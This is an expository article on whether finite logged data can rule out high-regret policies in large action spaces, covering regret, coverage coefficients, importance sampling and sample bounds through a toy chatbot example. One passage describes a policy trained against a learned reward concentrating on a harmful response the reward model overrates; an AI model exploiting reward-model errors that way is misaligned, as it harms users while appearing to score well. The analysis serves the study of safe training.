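# Whether finite data can rule out high-regret policies in large action spaces

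## Policies, regret, and what it means for data to rule a policy out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. The people who build a policy often have to work from existing data, because trying out actions on real patients or drivers would be dangerous. They then need to know whether the data can rule out a bad policy, meaning one that does much worse than the best available. With five possible actions, they can mostly do this by collecting enough records of each. When each action is a whole text written by a language model, any data set will contain only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, and it is much less clear which policies the data rule out.

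### States, actions and rewards

A state is the situation in which a decision arises, an action is one of the available options, and a reward is a number that scores the result. A policy gives, for each state, either a single action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action.

Most of what follows uses a small invented example. Suppose a chatbot receives only three prompts, all equally likely, and has 200 possible responses to each. Of those 200, 150 are harmful and earn reward 0, and the other 50 are acceptable and earn reward 1. The prompts are the states and the responses are the actions, so there are 600 state-action pairs. "Always send response 12" is a deterministic policy, and "pick one of the 200 at random" is a stochastic one.

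Each exchange ends after one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. A one-step problem like this is a contextual bandit. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of online advertising, where the state describes the web page, the action is the advertisement and the reward is a click.

If actions also change what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Treating a patient over several months is an example, since today's drug affects the patient's condition at the next visit. A policy in an MDP is judged by its return, the sum of the rewards over all steps, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that shrinks later rewards. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average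 return over the randomness in the policy and the environment. In a contextual bandit, J(π) is the average reward, so the chatbot that responds at random has J = 50/200 = 0.25.

### Why a language model's actions are whole responses

Murphy describes two ways to define an action for a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the environment only appends the next token. In the second, the complete response is the action, the prompt is the state, and the episode ends after that one step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws the same contrast, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training methods use the one-step view.

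The one-step view fits the way rewards arrive, because a judge scores the finished text. In the token view, every token except the last therefore earns nothing. The token view doesn't make the problem smaller either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives only 50,000 actions per step, but the states are partial texts, and there are astronomically many of them. As *REBEL* (2024) points out, the number of whole responses grows exponentially with their length. With the same vocabulary, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The toy chatbot's 200 responses represent a set of roughly that size.

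### Regret

An expected return of 0.25 means little until one knows what other policies achieve. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale where the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1:

regret(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

The maximum and minimum run over all policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides by the same range when comparing reward functions. Without this division, multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the shortfall by ten, even though behaviour would not change.

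For the chatbot, max J is 1 and min J is 0, so regret is the probability of a harmful response. The random policy has regret 0.75. A policy that responds acceptably to two prompts and harmfully to the third has regret 1/3. A policy is high-regret if its regret is at least L, a threshold that someone has to choose. The policy with one harmful response counts as high-regret at L = 0.3 but not at L = 0.5. Because regret is an average, it can be small even for a policy that occasionally causes a disaster. Under this scoring, a policy that does harm once in a million exchanges has regret 0.000001.

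Regret here is always a property of one fixed policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word in another common sense, for the loss a learner accumulates through bad choices while still learning.

### Occupancy and support

The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, written as a probability distribution over pairs. In a contextual bandit that is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. "Always send response 12" has occupancy 1/3 on three pairs and zero on the other 597, while the random policy has 1/600 on every pair. For an MDP, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the discounted version:

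d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over steps t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to 1. A policy affects expected return only through its occupancy. J(π) is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, divided by 1 − γ in an MDP. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same regret.

The support of a policy is the set of pairs that its occupancy gives positive probability. For example, the policy that always sends response 12 has three pairs in its support.

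The training data come from a probability distribution over state-action pairs, called the data distribution, which also has a support. If the data were recorded from a system in use, the policy that system followed is the logging policy. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) say that a logging policy has full support for another policy if it gives positive probability to every action the other policy might take. Where it doesn't, the data have what they call blind spots. A finer measure is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain that pair.

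### Learning from a fixed data set

A learner that acts can correct its mistakes. If it wrongly rates response 12 as excellent, it will send response 12, get a reward of 0 and revise the rating. An offline learner can't do this because it receives only a data set. Jiang and Xie explain that people accept this limitation because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students, and a learner that experiments on real ones makes its worst decisions early on, when it knows least. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the drawback, which is that safety then depends on what the data set covers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes choosing a new policy from old records as answering "what if" questions, and *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that logs contain no information about the rewards of actions the logging policy never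 chose.

Language models add a complication, because for most prompts no true reward is there to record. Developers learn one instead. In the standard procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model r, a learned estimate of the true reward, on the assumption that

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

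Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. In the last stage, training changes the language model to maximise the learned reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the reference model, which is the language model this stage starts from.

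The reward-model error, ε, is the average gap between learned and true reward under the data distribution, as a share of the reward range. Because ε is an average, it can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about a few responses. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy trained against the learned reward may concentrate on exactly the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the toy data are spread evenly over all 600 pairs, and the reward model is exactly right on 599 of them but assigns a reward of 1.01 instead of 0 to one harmful response to the first prompt. Then ε is 1.01/600, or about 0.0017. The policy that maximises the learned reward gives that harmful response every time the first prompt appears, and its regret is 1/3.

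### Three questions about ruling out

"The data rule out a bad policy" can mean several things, and they need separate answers.

The simplest way to test whether the data can show a particular policy to be good or bad is to reweight the log. This method multiplies each recorded reward by the probability that the candidate policy would have taken that action, divides by the probability that the logging policy took it, and averages the results. If the log comes from the random chatbot and the candidate always sends response 12, the records of response 12 get weight 200 and all others get weight 0, so only about 30 of 6,000 records contribute rewards to the estimate. Jiang and Xie show that the estimate is right on average as long as the logging policy gives positive probability to every action the candidate might take.

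A developer about to start training has a different worry: is the policy that comes out guaranteed to be good? Steier describes the usual form of such a guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within a set distance of the best. This is a claim about the data and the training rule together, and it has to hold for whatever policy the training might return. (A safe data distribution, roughly, is one that gives this assurance for every reward model with a small enough ε.)

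Having enough data to expose a bad policy does not guarantee that training will avoid it, nor is it necessary for avoiding it. In the example with ε = 0.0017, a log of 6,000 records would contain the overrated response about ten times, each time with reward 0, so reweighting would expose the bad policy. Maximising the reward model would still select that policy. In contrast, if a careful chatbot's logs contain only the 50 acceptable responses to each prompt, there is no evidence in them that the other 150 are harmful, so the logs cannot be used to expose any policy that chooses those responses. But a training rule that chooses only among logged responses will return a policy with regret 0.

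The remaining question is whether tests can certify a finished system. Testers don't have to infer what the policy would do, because they can run it on new prompts and judge the responses. Jiang and Xie recall a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) for a fixed predictor tested on n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true one. The same bound applies to a rate of harmful responses. With 10,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, and it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

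Testing a policy directly avoids this difficulty for common failures, but a margin of 1.4 points is no help with a harm that occurs once in a million exchanges. The test prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and testing requires fresh outputs and judgements, which the original data set cannot supply. Skalse and colleagues add that training a policy on a learned reward just to see how it behaves is expensive, and that a bad result leaves it unclear whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault. Liu and colleagues still list certifying safe deployment as an open problem.

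### Limits that more samples do not remove

Data can fail to rule out a policy because there are too few records, a problem that more records reduce. If 600 records are drawn uniformly at random from the chatbot's 600 pairs, about 220 pairs will be missing. With 6,000 records, the expected number of missing pairs is 0.03.

The careful chatbot's logs, by contrast, lack the same 450 of the 600 pairs whether they hold 600 records or six billion, because the data distribution excludes those pairs. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that, for any set of policies that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which learning by reweighting can return a policy that falls short of the best, even with infinite data. The shortfall can equal the reward range times the largest probability that any policy in the set gives to unlogged actions.

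In their numerical example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. The method may return the bad policy if it takes unlogged actions 60% of the time, because an unlogged action adds nothing to the reweighted average. This is equivalent to scoring the action 0, the best possible reward. If all those actions earn −1, the estimate omits 0.6 of the bad policy's loss and puts its value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

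The theorem concerns one method, but any method that uses only the logs has the same problem. The logs would be identical whether the 150 unlogged responses were harmful or better than anything in the log, so no calculation on the logs can distinguish the two cases. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, therefore treats the ban on new data as a fundamental limit on the best policy that any algorithm can learn. Getting past this limit requires an assumption that links the rewards of unlogged responses to those of logged ones. Every reward model relies on such an assumption, since it scores new texts by their similarity to its training texts, and a guarantee that depends on the assumption can fail if the assumption is false.

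Removing the distribution limit still leaves the question of sample size. Jiang and Xie warn against looking only at the infinite-data case, because a method can be correct in the limit and still need impractically many records to get close. For decisions made over H steps, their guarantee for plain reweighting can require a number of records that grows exponentially with H, even when the log supports everything the candidate policy does.

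## Counting the policies, and which count matters

Whether a data set can rule out every high-regret policy depends much more on how many policies each record gives evidence about than on how many policies there are. The total is usually enormous, but that alone doesn't make the task impossible.

### The number of policies

A deterministic policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies.

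The toy chatbot has 200 responses and three prompts, so it has 200³ = 8,000,000 deterministic policies. They divide up as follows:

| Prompts with a harmful response | Number of policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50³ = 125,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 × 150 × 50² = 1,125,000 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 × 150² × 50 = 3,375,000 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 150³ = 3,375,000 | 1 |

At a threshold of L = 0.5, the 6,750,000 policies (84% of the total) that do harm on at least two prompts count as high-regret.

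In an MDP the policy may also change with the time step. A doctor might prescribe one drug in the first week and another in the sixth, even if the patient's condition is the same. Such a policy picks an action for every combination of state and step, so there are |A|^(H|S|) possible policies over H steps. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) use this count in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. If the chatbot could follow a different rule in each of three rounds, it would have about 5 × 10^20 policies.

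A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000^500 = 10^2,500 responses of 500 tokens to a single prompt. With 1,000 prompts, there are 10^2,500,000 deterministic policies.

The number of policies is even larger if each token counts as an action. The states are then partial texts, about 10^2,495 of them per prompt, which gives about 100,000^(10^2,495) policies. But a deterministic policy still writes only one response to the prompt and passes through only 500 partial texts. Nearly all the extra policies differ only in how they would continue texts they never write. So |A|^|S| depends heavily on how one describes the problem, which already makes it a doubtful measure of difficulty.

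### Why the data needed grow only with the logarithm

For one fixed policy with n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by α or more is at most 2·exp(−2nα²), by Hoeffding's inequality (the bound used earlier for test results). This bound falls exponentially as n grows.

To cover N policies at once, one adds a union bound, which is the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of each. The chance that any of the N averages is off by α or more is therefore at most 2N·exp(−2nα²), as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

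n = ln(2N/δ) / (2α²)

and putting in N = |A|^|S| gives

n = (|S| ln|A| + ln(2/δ)) / (2α²)

For the chatbot, with accuracy α = 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), |S| ln|A| is 15.9 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives about 3,900 samples. A single policy would need 738, so eight million policies need only about five times as many samples as one.

With these samples, the estimate for the best policy, whose true value is 1, is at least 0.95. A policy that does harm on two or three prompts has a true value of at most 1/3, so its estimate is at most 0.39. The data therefore rule out all 6,750,000 such policies at once. The policy with the highest estimate is also safe to choose. Yin and colleagues give the general argument that the best policy's estimate is too low by at most α and the chosen policy's estimate is too high by at most α, so regret is at most 2α, which is 0.1 here.

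There are infinitely many stochastic policies, but including them requires no extra data in this example. The value of a stochastic policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic ones, and its estimate is the same weighted average of their estimates, so the same accuracy holds for stochastic policies.

All of this assumes that every sample gives a score for every policy. For the chatbot, a sample would have to be a prompt together with the rewards of all 200 responses to it. One could then look up how any of the eight million policies would have done. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, point out that ordinary supervised learning works like this, since one labelled example is enough to check the prediction of every candidate rule. (For the toy chatbot the formula is actually far too cautious. Its rewards are fixed,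 so seeing each prompt once would settle everything. The formula also covers noisy rewards, such as scores from judges who disagree.)

Under the same assumption, a language model with one prompt and 10^2,500 possible responses would need about 1.15 million samples, which is large but not astronomical. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, here the prompts, because |S| is outside the logarithm. A thousand prompts would take 1.15 billion samples, and people send a chatbot far more than a thousand different prompts.

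One way to avoid this is to count only the policies that training could produce. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(16 billion) settings, however many prompts there are. With that count, the formula gives a sample size of about 2.2 trillion. No one could collect that many human judgements, but the number no longer depends on |S| or |A|.

Kearns and colleagues do better by replacing the logarithm of the count with the VC dimension. For two actions, this is the largest number of situations in which a set of policies can produce every possible combination of choices. If the dimension is d, the policies can behave in at most (em/d)^d different ways on m situations, where e is about 2.718. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, that is about 10^24 ways, compared with 10^301 possible combinations. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*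 instead uses a covering number, which counts nearly identical policies as one.

The union bound also requires more data than necessary, because it adds up the policies' failure probabilities as if no two policies ever failed together. For deterministic policies in an MDP, Yin and colleagues' union bound requires about |S| times as many episodes as their lower bound. They remove that extra factor for policies close to the one that looks best in the data.

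### What fails when the log holds one reward per prompt

A real log contains only the reward for the response the chatbot sent. A record of response 12 to the first prompt is direct evidence only about policies that give response 12 to that prompt. These are 40,000 of the eight million policies, or 0.5%.

The formula needs 3,917 scores for each policy. If the log comes from the random chatbot, 3,917 records give only about 20 scores per policy. The margin that holds for all eight million policies is then about 0.7 instead of 0.05, so the estimates rule out almost no policies.

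The crudest remedy is to try every policy separately. That takes 3,917 × 8,000,000, or about 31 billion, exchanges, because the logarithm no longer keeps the total small. Separate trials do make sense for a short list of finalists, which is how *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) uses them. The number of episodes per candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the total is that figure times the number of candidates.

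Random logging needs much less data, because different policies can share records. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested this on the Yahoo! front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo! showed some visitors articles picked at random from a pool of about 20, and logged about 40 million events. To evaluate a policy, the researchers kept only the events in which the policy would have picked the same article. Each event matches with probability about 1/20, which leaves about two million usable events per policy. The estimated click rates came very close to those in live use. The researchers also warned that the method discards (|A| − 1)/|A| of the log, where |A| is the number of actions, which becomes a problem when there are many actions.

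For the chatbot, 3,917 matching records per policy would take about 200 × 3,917 = 783,400 records, plus some extra because the number of matches varies by chance. Grading all 200 responses to each of 3,917 prompts also takes 783,400 grades. Kearns and colleagues found a similar result for sequential problems. They describe a *trajectory tree*, in which a simulator tries every action at every step so that every policy can be scored on the same tree. The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but each tree is huge, so the total experience needed is close to that for random episodes.

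Seeing only one reward therefore multiplies the data needed by |A|, on top of the logarithm. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, note that this is unavoidable for contextual bandits in general, since the known lower bounds grow like |A|/α². A developer could collect 200 times as much data, but not 10^2,500 times as much, and that larger factor would remain even if the developer were choosing between only a handful of policies that the logging had not been designed to test.

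Classification with exactly one correct label is an exception, because a correct guess also reveals that every other label is wrong. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) describes a simple way to use this, which is to guess at random and train on the fraction 1/|A| of examples where the guess was right. Erez and colleagues use the correct guesses to work out a better way of guessing, and need a number of samples proportional to (|A|^9 + 1/α²) ln(N/δ), where |A| no longer multiplies 1/α². But with 200 labels, |A|^9 is about 5 × 10^20, so their method needs fewer samples than random guessing only if the required α is below about one in a billion. The single-label assumption also doesn't hold for the chatbot, which has 50 acceptable responses to each prompt.

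Using similarity between actions is a more promising way to reduce the data needed. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, studies systems that choose among thousands or millions of items. If a few shared factors explain most of the differences in reward, evidence about one item also informs estimates for others. For a learner that can experiment, Aouali proves that the accumulated loss then depends on an effective number of actions, which can be far below |A|. If the chatbot's 200 responses fell into ten groups, and all responses in a group earned the same reward, the number of records needed would fall from 783,400 to about 39,000. But if a group contained 19 acceptable responses and one harmful one, the group's average would hide the harmful one.

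### Policies that have no state-action pair in common

The number of policies is also a poor guide to whether some bad policy must be short of data. Two policies that differ on one prompt out of a thousand share nearly all their state-action pairs, so data on one are mostly data on the other. The harder case is a set of policies with pairwise disjoint supports, meaning that no two ever visit the same state-action pair.

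Such a set can contain at most |A| policies. If an episode can start in state s, then every policy sometimes has to choose an action there, because the policy doesn't affect where episodes start. Every policy's support therefore contains at least one pair (s, a). Only |A| pairs begin with s, and two policies with disjoint supports can't both contain the same one. The policies "always take action 1", "always take action 2" and so on reach this limit, since there are |A| of them and no two have a pair in common.

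At most 200 of the chatbot's eight million policies can therefore be pairwise disjoint, and all 200 can be bad, with regret of at least 2/3. For example, 50 could respond harmfully to every prompt, 50 acceptably to the first prompt only, 50 to the second only and 50 to the third only. This set can use each of the 600 prompt-response pairs exactly once. If L is above 2/3, the largest disjoint set of bad policies has 150 members, because each must use a different one of the 150 harmful responses to every prompt.

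Because these supports are disjoint and the data distribution's probabilities sum to 1, at least one of the 200 policies has no more than 1/200 of the probability on its pairs. Large reward-model errors on those pairs barely change ε, which is why a theorem on safe data distributions relies on disjoint supports. With 10^2,500 responses to a prompt, even a trillion records would leave almost every policy in such a set with no data.

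### The chance of matching a policy on several states

In a contextual bandit, a record is useful for evaluating a policy if the logged action matches the one the policy would choose. In an MDP, the logged actions may have to match the policy's choices at several steps before the episode reaches a relevant state. For example, if a patient reaches a certain condition only after three particular treatment decisions, episodes in which the doctor made any of those decisions differently never reach that condition.

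A uniformly random logging policy takes any given action with probability 1/|A|, independently in each state, so it agrees with a given deterministic policy on k distinct states with probability |A|^(−k). With 200 actions, that is 1 in 200 for one state, 1 in 40,000 for two and 1 in 8,000,000 for three. The toy chatbot needs only k = 1, because each exchange has a single prompt and separate records can cover the three prompts. If the three prompts instead came up in one conversation, and any departure from the policy led the conversation elsewhere, only one random conversation in eight million would follow the policy to the end.

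Kearns and colleagues analyse random logging with two actions and policies that may depend on the whole history. Every step is then a new situation, so an episode of H steps matches a given policy with probability 1/2^H. They show that

2^(H+3) × (V/α)² × ln(2N/δ)

episodes are enough to estimate all N policies to within α, where V is the largest possible return. With V = 1, eight million policies and the same accuracy and confidence as before, this is about 64 million episodes for 10 steps and 66 billion for 20. A thousand times as many policies would add only about 35%, while a single extra step doubles the number.

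The exponent should not always be the number of steps, however. Jiang and Xie give the example of an MDP with one state, two actions and a random logging policy. Over 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches "always take action 1" throughout, so reweighting whole episodes works very badly. But the problem is easy, because the policy chooses in only one state and half of all logged steps show what that choice leads to. Here k is 1, however long the episode. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves an exponential lower bound on the number of episodes needed, and the number of states limits the exponent in a similar way.

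For a language model, using k gives the same answer however one defines an action. If the whole response is the action, there is one state and the chance of a match is 10^(−2,500). If each token is an action, the model passes through 500 distinct partial texts and the chance is 100,000^(−500), which also equals 10^(−2,500).

### Which count governs which question

Doubling the chatbot's responses from 200 to 400 changes the three counts by very different amounts:

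| Count | With 200 responses | With 400 responses | Question it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | 8,000,000 | 64,000,000 | How many samples are enough if each one scores every policy? (3,917, rising to 4,333) |
| Most policies with pairwise disjoint supports | 200 | 400 | Must some bad policy have very little data on its pairs? |
| Chance that random logging matches a policy on k states | 1 in 200^k | 1 in 400^k | How many episodes must random logging collect to show what a given policy leads to? |

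The table gives the chance of a match under uniform logging, which is the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the policies to be evaluated. Language models give most of their probability to plausible text, so a log of their responses will match another sensible model far more often than once in 10^2,500 tries. For such a log, the probability that the logging policy gave to each action replaces 1/|A|. Jiang and Xie point out that the ratio between two stochastic policies can stay moderate even with infinitely many actions.

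## Measuring how well logged data cover a policy

The coverage coefficient measures how often a log contains the state-action pairs that a policy would visit. This varies between policies, so a large log can be enough to estimate one policy's value accurately and still provide no information about another's.

### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max over all pairs (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

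where d_π is the policy's occupancy and d_D is the data distribution. The lowest possible value is 1, when the data follow the policy's own occupancy. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data never contain. In a contextual bandit the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the ratio reduces to π(a|s) / π_D(a|s), the candidate's probability of a response divided by the logging policy's.

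Here are three possible logs from the toy chatbot. The uniform log comes from a chatbot that picks at random from all 200 responses. The concentrated log comes from one that sends one particular acceptable response to each prompt 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 199. The careful log contains only the 50 acceptable responses to each prompt, all equally often.

| Log | Candidate policy | Coverage coefficient | Expected matches in 6,000 records |
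|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any deterministic policy | 200 | 30 |
| Concentrated | Always the favourite | 1.1 | 5,400 |
| Concentrated | Never the favourite | 1,990 | 3 |
| Careful | Always an acceptable response | 50 | 120 |
| Careful | Always a harmful response | Infinite | 0 |

Concentrated logging covers the favourite policy almost perfectly, but it covers every other deterministic policy about ten times worse than uniform logging does.

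No logging policy can cover every policy well when |A| is large. The probabilities of the |A| responses to a prompt add up to 1, so at least one response has probability 1/|A| or less. The deterministic policy that always sends the least-logged response therefore has a coefficient of at least |A|. Uniform logging gives every deterministic policy a coefficient of exactly |A|, so it is the best choice for covering every policy. Collecting more data on some prompts than on others doesn't lower this bound. For every deterministic policy to have a coefficient of at most C, each prompt-response pair would need a data probability of at least p(s)/C, where p(s) is the prompt's probability. Those minimums add up to |A|/C, which can't exceed 1, so C must be at least |A|.

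This is why the literature distinguishes all-policy coverage, a bound on the coefficient of every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, a bound for one particular policy. Single-policy coverage is enough to value one candidate. It isn't enough for someone who estimates many policies and picks the highest figure, because a badly covered policy can come out on top by luck. Jiang and Xie's guarantee for that procedure depends on the largest coefficient in the whole set. (Training rules that penalise uncovered policies can need less.)

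All-policy coverage is much harder to achieve when decisions are sequential. Jiang and Xie note that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, some policy has a coefficient of at least |A|^H over H steps, whatever the data distribution. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every state-action pair can be reached by some policy. Spreading the data evenly over all pairs would cover every policy, but the coefficient would grow with the number of states.

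The largest ratio can also make coverage look worse than it is. Suppose a candidate sends a well-logged response 99.9% of the time and an unlogged one 0.1% of the time. Its largest ratio is infinite, yet the unlogged response can change its average reward by at most 0.1% of the reward range. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a coverage profile, which is the share of a policy's responses for which the ratio is at least N. In this example, that share is 0.001 for any large N.

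Chen and colleagues developed the profile to study a different task, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the best. They proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for this method to work. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the average logarithm of the ratio grew in proportion to the length of the text, but the profile did not. They warn that one can't generally estimate the profile, because it depends on the unknown probabilities behind the data. Developers don't have this problem if their own model generated the logged data and they stored its probabilities.

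### Importance sampling

The reweighting method described earlier is called importance sampling. For one-step decisions, the estimate from n records is

(1/n) × the sum over records i of [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_D(aᵢ|sᵢ)] × rᵢ

It is right on average because the logging probabilities cancel. The logging policy sends response a with probability π_D(a|s), and multiplying that by the weight gives π(a|s), which is how often the candidate would have sent it:

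sum over a of π_D(a|s) × [π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)] × r(s, a) = sum over a of π(a|s) × r(s, a)

The right-hand side is the candidate's expected reward for that prompt. The cancellation fails for any response with π_D(a|s) = 0.

The argument also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the reward. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that usage logs of language models often violate this assumption, because users who prefer a certain model may also judge answers differently. Suppose two models are equally good, but novices rate every answer 0.9 and experts rate every answer 0.6. If the two groups are equally large, and 80% of novices choose model A while 80% of experts choose model B, the average logged rating is 0.84 for A and 0.66 for B. More records of the same kind would not remove that gap. Jin and Syrgkanis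 prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with a simulator that reruns the candidate models on stored requests, is enough to recover the true values. The large log then only makes the estimates more precise.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one log. The weights average 1, and their squares average at most C(π). With rewards between 0 and 1, the typical error from n records is therefore at most about √(C(π)/n). A candidate that always responds acceptably has a true value of 1. With 6,000 records, the typical error in estimating that value is 0.18 from the uniform log and 0.09 from the careful one. From the concentrated log, it is 0.004 if the candidate always sends the favourite and 0.58 if it never does. Reducing that 0.58 to 0.05 would take about 800,000 records.

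When an episode has several steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and it multiplies the episode's total return. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and one doesn't need to know them. But the product can become enormous. If no single ratio exceeds C_A, the product can be as large as C_A^H, and Jiang and Xie's error bound is, up to a constant factor,

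|estimate − J(π)| ≤ V × √(C_A^H × ln(1/δ) / n)

where V is the largest possible return, n is now the number of episodes, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

When a language model writes 500 tokens with a ratio of at most 1.1 per token, the weight can still reach 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20. With a ratio of at most 1.002, the largest possible weight is about 2.7. Jiang and Xie conclude that the exponential factor is harmless only if C_A exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H, which restricts the method to policies very close to the logging policy.

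### From whole episodes to state-action pairs

Sometimes the exponential growth comes from the estimation method even though the data are adequate. In the earlier one-state example, with 1,000 random episodes of 20 steps, the error bound for "always take action 1" is over 30 times the largest return. Yet the policy's coverage coefficient is only 2, because half of the logged steps use action 1.

Value-function methods make use of those steps. The value function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

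Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of Q_π(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. A standard method, fitted-Q evaluation, starts from a guess f₀. In each round it computes the reward plus γ times the previous guess for the next step, for every logged step, and then fits a new function to those targets.

Suppose action 1 always earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the initial guess is 0. The successive estimates for "always take action 1" are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching the true value of 10. Each round uses every logged instance of action 1, even in episodes that also contain action 2.

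Jiang and Xie's analysis shows why it is enough to cover state-action pairs. The Bellman error of a guess f at a pair is the gap between f(s, a) and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with f in place of Q_π. They prove that the error in the policy's estimated value is exactly the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Fitting makes the squared Bellman error small on average over the data. The average over the policy's pairs can be larger, but by no more than a factor of C(π). For a related method that minimises the Bellman error directly, this leads to a bound of

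|estimate − J(π)| ≤ V/(1 − γ) × √(C(π) × ln(|F|/δ) / n)

again up to a constant factor, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions and n is now the number of logged steps. The factor C_A^H has gone.

The improvement requires two assumptions that importance sampling doesn't. The state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, so that evidence from different episodes is interchangeable. The set of candidate functions must also be Bellman complete, meaning that putting any of them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives another function in the set.

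Bellman completeness is a demanding condition. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that fitted-Q evaluation can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter set of functions that contains the true Q_π. In ordinary regression, allowing more functions can fix a poor fit. Here, it may move the set further from completeness, because each added function brings a new requirement. According to Che's survey, no method can solve some problems with a practical amount of data, even if the set contains every policy's value function and the data cover every policy. These problems become solvable if the set is Bellman complete or, for linear value functions, if the data consist of whole episodes produced by some policy.

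Choosing a policy is harder than valuing one. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) constructed problems where the best policy has a coefficient of at most 2 and a Bellman-complete set of just four functions contains that policy's value function. The number of records needed is still at least on the order of √|S| or 1/Δ², whichever is smaller, where |S| is the number of states and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. With a trillion states and a gap of 0.001, that is about a million records. The first action in these problems leads to one of two large groups of states, and the only clues in the log to which group a state belongs to are repeat appearances of the same state and the small difference in reward.

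For language models, C(π) can grow exponentially with text length even when the method uses value functions. If each token is an action, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial text, so the coverage ratio for that text is the same product of per-token ratios as in importance sampling.

### Measuring coverage by features

One can do without data on every pair if rewards follow a pattern. Suppose that a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(s, a), describes each pair, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The data then only have to reveal d unknown weights. Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data and Σ_π its average over the pairs the policy visits. Jiang and Xie give this replacement for C(π):

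max over directions u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u)

It is finite as long as the data vary in every direction of feature space that the policy uses, even if many individual pairs are missing.

In the earlier variant of the chatbot, the 200 responses fall into ten groups, and all the responses in a group earn the same reward. The features are indicators, one for each group. If a log contains only one distinct response from each group, all equally often, then C(π) is infinite for a policy that sends any of the other 190, but the feature-based coefficient is at most 10.

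For estimating only a policy's average reward, Jiang and Xie give a still weaker requirement:

φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄

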